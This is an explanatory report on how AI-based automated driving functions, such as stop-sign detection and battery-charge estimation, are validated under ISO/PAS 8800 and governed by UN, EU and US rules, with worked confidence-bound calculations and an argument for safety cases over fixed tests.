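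The developer starts from the vehicle's safety requirements and assigns some of them to the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists further sources of requirements, including the definition of the input space, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. The process is iterative. If the network can't meet a requirement, or the developer can't find enough evidence that it does, the developer can change the car instead, for example by adding another kind of sensor. A manufacturer that could not demonstrate the 0.2% miss rate at night could also exclude night driving from the ODD.

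ISO/PAS 8800 names properties the data should have, such as completeness, independence, representativeness and traceability. Abbaspour and colleagues give examples of violations. A data set without night scenes is incomplete if the car is supposed to drive at night. Training and test data are not independent if they contain successive frames of the same video, or if they all come from the same streets in the same weather. These demands are sensible, but the developer must still decide how many night scenes are enough.

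That decision needs a target, and ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't supply one. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive the car in some situations but require a person to take over on request. The criticism seems fair, because the conversion from a crash target to a miss rate for stop signs relied on several uncertain factors.

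A standard probably could not prescribe one number of samples for every network, because a stricter limit on the failure rate requires proportionally more samples. Skoglund and colleagues list statistical testing "with the desired confidence interval" among suitable methods, along with noise tests, expert-designed cases and searches for likely errors. The developer still has to choose the confidence level.

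UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the safety case for the complete vehicle. It lists many hazards and topics that the safety case must address, but sets no pass-fail limits for driving performance. Two companies could conform to it with test sets of very different sizes, if each can defend its choice.

### A requirement for 10,000 images

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how a company might turn the data properties of ISO/PAS 8800 into requirements that software can check. Their requirements include at least 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validating a network that labels every part of a road scene, and at least 2,200 frames of real-world test data.

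They list seven cases to try out the first check. A data set of 11,000 annotated images passes, and one of 9,000 fails. A set of 11,000 images also fails if the labelling process missed 1,500 of them, leaving only 9,500 with annotations. This is a useful way to catch mistakes in data handling.

The case study gives no derivation for the required 10,000 images. Reviewers are supposed to confirm that this many images are "statistically adequate" for the ODD, but the case study contains no target error rate, confidence level or calculation that they could use. It gives no calculation for the 2,200 test frames either. Passing the size check therefore doesn't show that a data set is large enough. Ten thousand annotated images of one street on one afternoon would also pass this check, although they should fail others.

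If the stop-sign network were tested on 2,200 independent frames, each showing a sign, and missed none, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.14% at 95% confidence, within the 0.2% target. A single miss would raise the limit to 0.22%, above the target. If the frames came from 44 drives with 50 frames each, and were as strongly correlated as in the earlier example, they would count as only about 140 independent frames. Even with no misses, the upper limit would then be roughly 2%.

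A third requirement allows the data to include pedestrians who are up to 70% hidden, and the check rejects an example at 70.1%. This limit may keep out doubtful labels, but a test set built to it provides no evidence about how the network handles a child who is three-quarters hidden behind a parked car. Abbaspour and colleagues also add simulated scenes with hazardous shadows to the test data. The developer has to report the results on these scenes separately, because the combined data no longer represent real road conditions.

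### A network that estimates battery charge

Skoglund and colleagues apply ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a simpler network, which estimates an electric car's remaining battery charge from voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. ISO 21448 isn't needed here, because the function uses no complex sensors such as cameras.

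One approach is to surround the network with a "safety cage" rather than try to prove that it is almost always right. The cage is a simple conventional monitor that checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output before the battery overheats. The developer can then build and assess the monitor under ISO 26262, and use ISO/PAS 8800 for the network. If the monitor can't catch every dangerous kind of failure, safety still depends on the network for the rest.

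The researchers simulated defective sensors by forcing one bit of a 64-bit input to stay at 0 or 1 for an entire discharge cycle. They tested both values for 62 bits in each of the three inputs, for a total of 372 faults. Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the network's output and temperature faults the smallest. But when bits were stuck at 0, the temperature readings changed the most, so the size of the change in an input was not a reliable guide to the error it would cause.

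These faults also differ in how easily a monitor can detect them. Valid inputs to the network are between 0 and 1, so a simple range check would catch the fault when one bit stuck at 1 turns a reading of 0.4 into 1.6. But one bit stuck at 0 can turn 0.9 into almost zero, which is still within the range, so the monitor would need to compare the reading with other sensors.

The 372 faults don't show how often the network errs when its sensors work, so they can't replace a sample of normal use. The training data came from only six discharge cycles and included no charging, although overcharging is the main danger. Skoglund and colleagues expect the results to carry over but didn't test this, and they leave evaluating the monitor itself to future work.

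A safety cage is also harder to build for stop signs than for batteries. Voltage and temperature measurements reveal a battery problem regardless of the network's estimate, but no simple sensor can detect that a car has overlooked a sign. The closest equivalent is a map of known signs, which would miss temporary ones.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the date given in ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems, one for each of the two treaties it administers. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other text belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, and is listed as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks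 vehicle regulations. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement then starts its own process for writing all or part of such a text into national law, and notifies the forum if it decides it can't.

Both texts cover systems from Level 3 upwards and leave out ordinary driver assistance. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft of the global regulation set no single performance figure for this. The required evidence has four main parts:

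- **A safety management system.** The company needs procedures for finding and controlling risks over the whole life of the system, and auditors examine them.
- **A safety case.** It has to cover the whole task of driving, from steering and braking to signalling.
- **Credible tests.** The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the company must show that its test environments, including simulators, are good enough for the purpose.
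- **Monitoring in service.** The company tracks and reports how its vehicles perform after sale, and each vehicle records safety-relevant data.

The approval authority also runs confirmatory tests. According to a proposed explanation of this provision, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor can choose scenarios based on the ODD and the claims in the safety case. The tests may be simulated and may reach the edge of the ODD or go beyond it. An assessor could therefore check whether a car detects that it has left the conditions it was designed for, which no test set from inside the ODD can show.

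The GlobalAutoRegs summaries of *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) and *ADS* (2026) mention no requirement specific to neural networks or their training data. A proposal for a UN working group on AI, discussed in March 2025 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs, pointed out that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. According to another document on GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems don't learn while driving, and retraining produces a new version that the manufacturer has to validate again.

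Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under the treaty notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, member countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect around 30 January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. The forum may adopt the accompanying guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so authorities could receive the first applications before the guidance on how to judge them is final. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a request to authorise a working group to draft amendments to both texts, with final drafts due by January 2029.

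### The European Union's rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a set area, vehicles that follow a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. Under the regulation, a risk is "unreasonable" if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The regulation lists missed detections among the hazards that can arise without any fault, so it covers an overlooked stop sign.

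The manufacturer has to submit its acceptance criteria, explain how it selected its scenarios, and describe its test methods. Apart from an indicative figure for deaths per hour of operation, which applies to the whole vehicle, the manufacturer has to propose criteria that the authority will accept. The regulation also defines an identification number for the software relevant to the approval, so an approval can be traced to particular software.

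*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March 2026, adds detailed requirements for valet parking. It caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. Before then, a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type per year in the EU. The regulation prepares for a change to this limit, which the European Commission wants to lift for valet parking first, because the technology is ready for mass production and new UN requirements on steering and braking allow such cars to meet the EU's rules for whole vehicles.

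It also comes closer to a fixed test than the older rules do. In one scenario, testers place a small object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or just past the top of a ramp, and the car must stop each time. Even if these positions were a random sample of parking situations, eight successes would show at 95% confidence only that the car fails in fewer than about 31% of them. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies the object's size. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing and may demand more scenarios, so the strictness of the test depends largely on the authority.

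### The United States

In the United States, no authority approves a car model before it goes on sale. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and seek a recall if it finds a problem. These standards are mainly designed around human drivers (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and none tests whether an automated driving system recognises a stop sign. Federal evidence about such a failure therefore comes largely from cars already on the road, through crash reports, investigations and recalls like those of Waymo's robotaxis.

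In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (December 2020), NHTSA asked for comments on how to define and assess the safety of automated driving objectively. Six years later, the US still has no standard for doing so. The current plan, in the regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, is to identify "behavioral competencies", things an automated car must be able to do, and to assess them with objective and repeatable tests. The plan is at the pre-rule stage, and a first request for comments is scheduled for October 2026. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials want a final rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

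NHTSA is updating its technical guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017. A paper it submitted to the UN working group in October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes safety cases and behavioural competencies among the possible chapters.

### Safety cases or fixed tests?

Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, argues for fixed tests so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", Claims Journal reports. Manufacturers need that certainty under self-certification, because no official reads a safety case before the car goes on sale, and a company can hardly certify that it meets a standard open to interpretation. A fixed test also treats all companies alike. With a safety case, the manufacturer writes the argument and usually proposes the criteria, and two authorities might judge the same argument differently, particularly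 if they have no agreed way to audit AI development. An assessor without statistical training might mistakenly accept 1,000 perfect images as proof of a miss rate below 0.2%.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation sets performance requirements and tests for automated driving systems. The Commission argues that these systems are too complex for the requirements and tests to be enough, so the manufacturer must also document that its system is free of unreasonable risk in all relevant scenarios and throughout the system's life.

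For perception networks, the statistics support the Commission. A car that overlooks one stop sign in 100 would pass a test of ten independent approaches 90% of the time. A repeatable test is even less informative, because ten approaches to the same clean sign in the same light provide little more information than one. Manufacturers will also know a published test in advance and can tune their networks to it, as developers do when they reuse a test set. A test can also end too early to reveal a fault. For example, a test that ended once the car stopped would have missed the fault in Waymo's handling of school buses.

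Fixed tests are still useful because they quickly expose a system that can't handle common situations, and the UN rules still include them in the confirmatory tests. But fixed tests can't show that a rare failure is rare enough. To judge that, an authority needs the manufacturer's own data and an argument about what those data represent.

Morrison's demand for certainty points to a weakness in the safety-case approach, but a common driving test is not the only remedy. A regulator could require manufacturers to state in every safety case, before testing begins, the failure-rate target, the population of road situations, the number of independent samples and the confidence level. Manufacturers would then know what result they need, assessors could check the calculation, and a parking system and a robotaxi could still have different tests.
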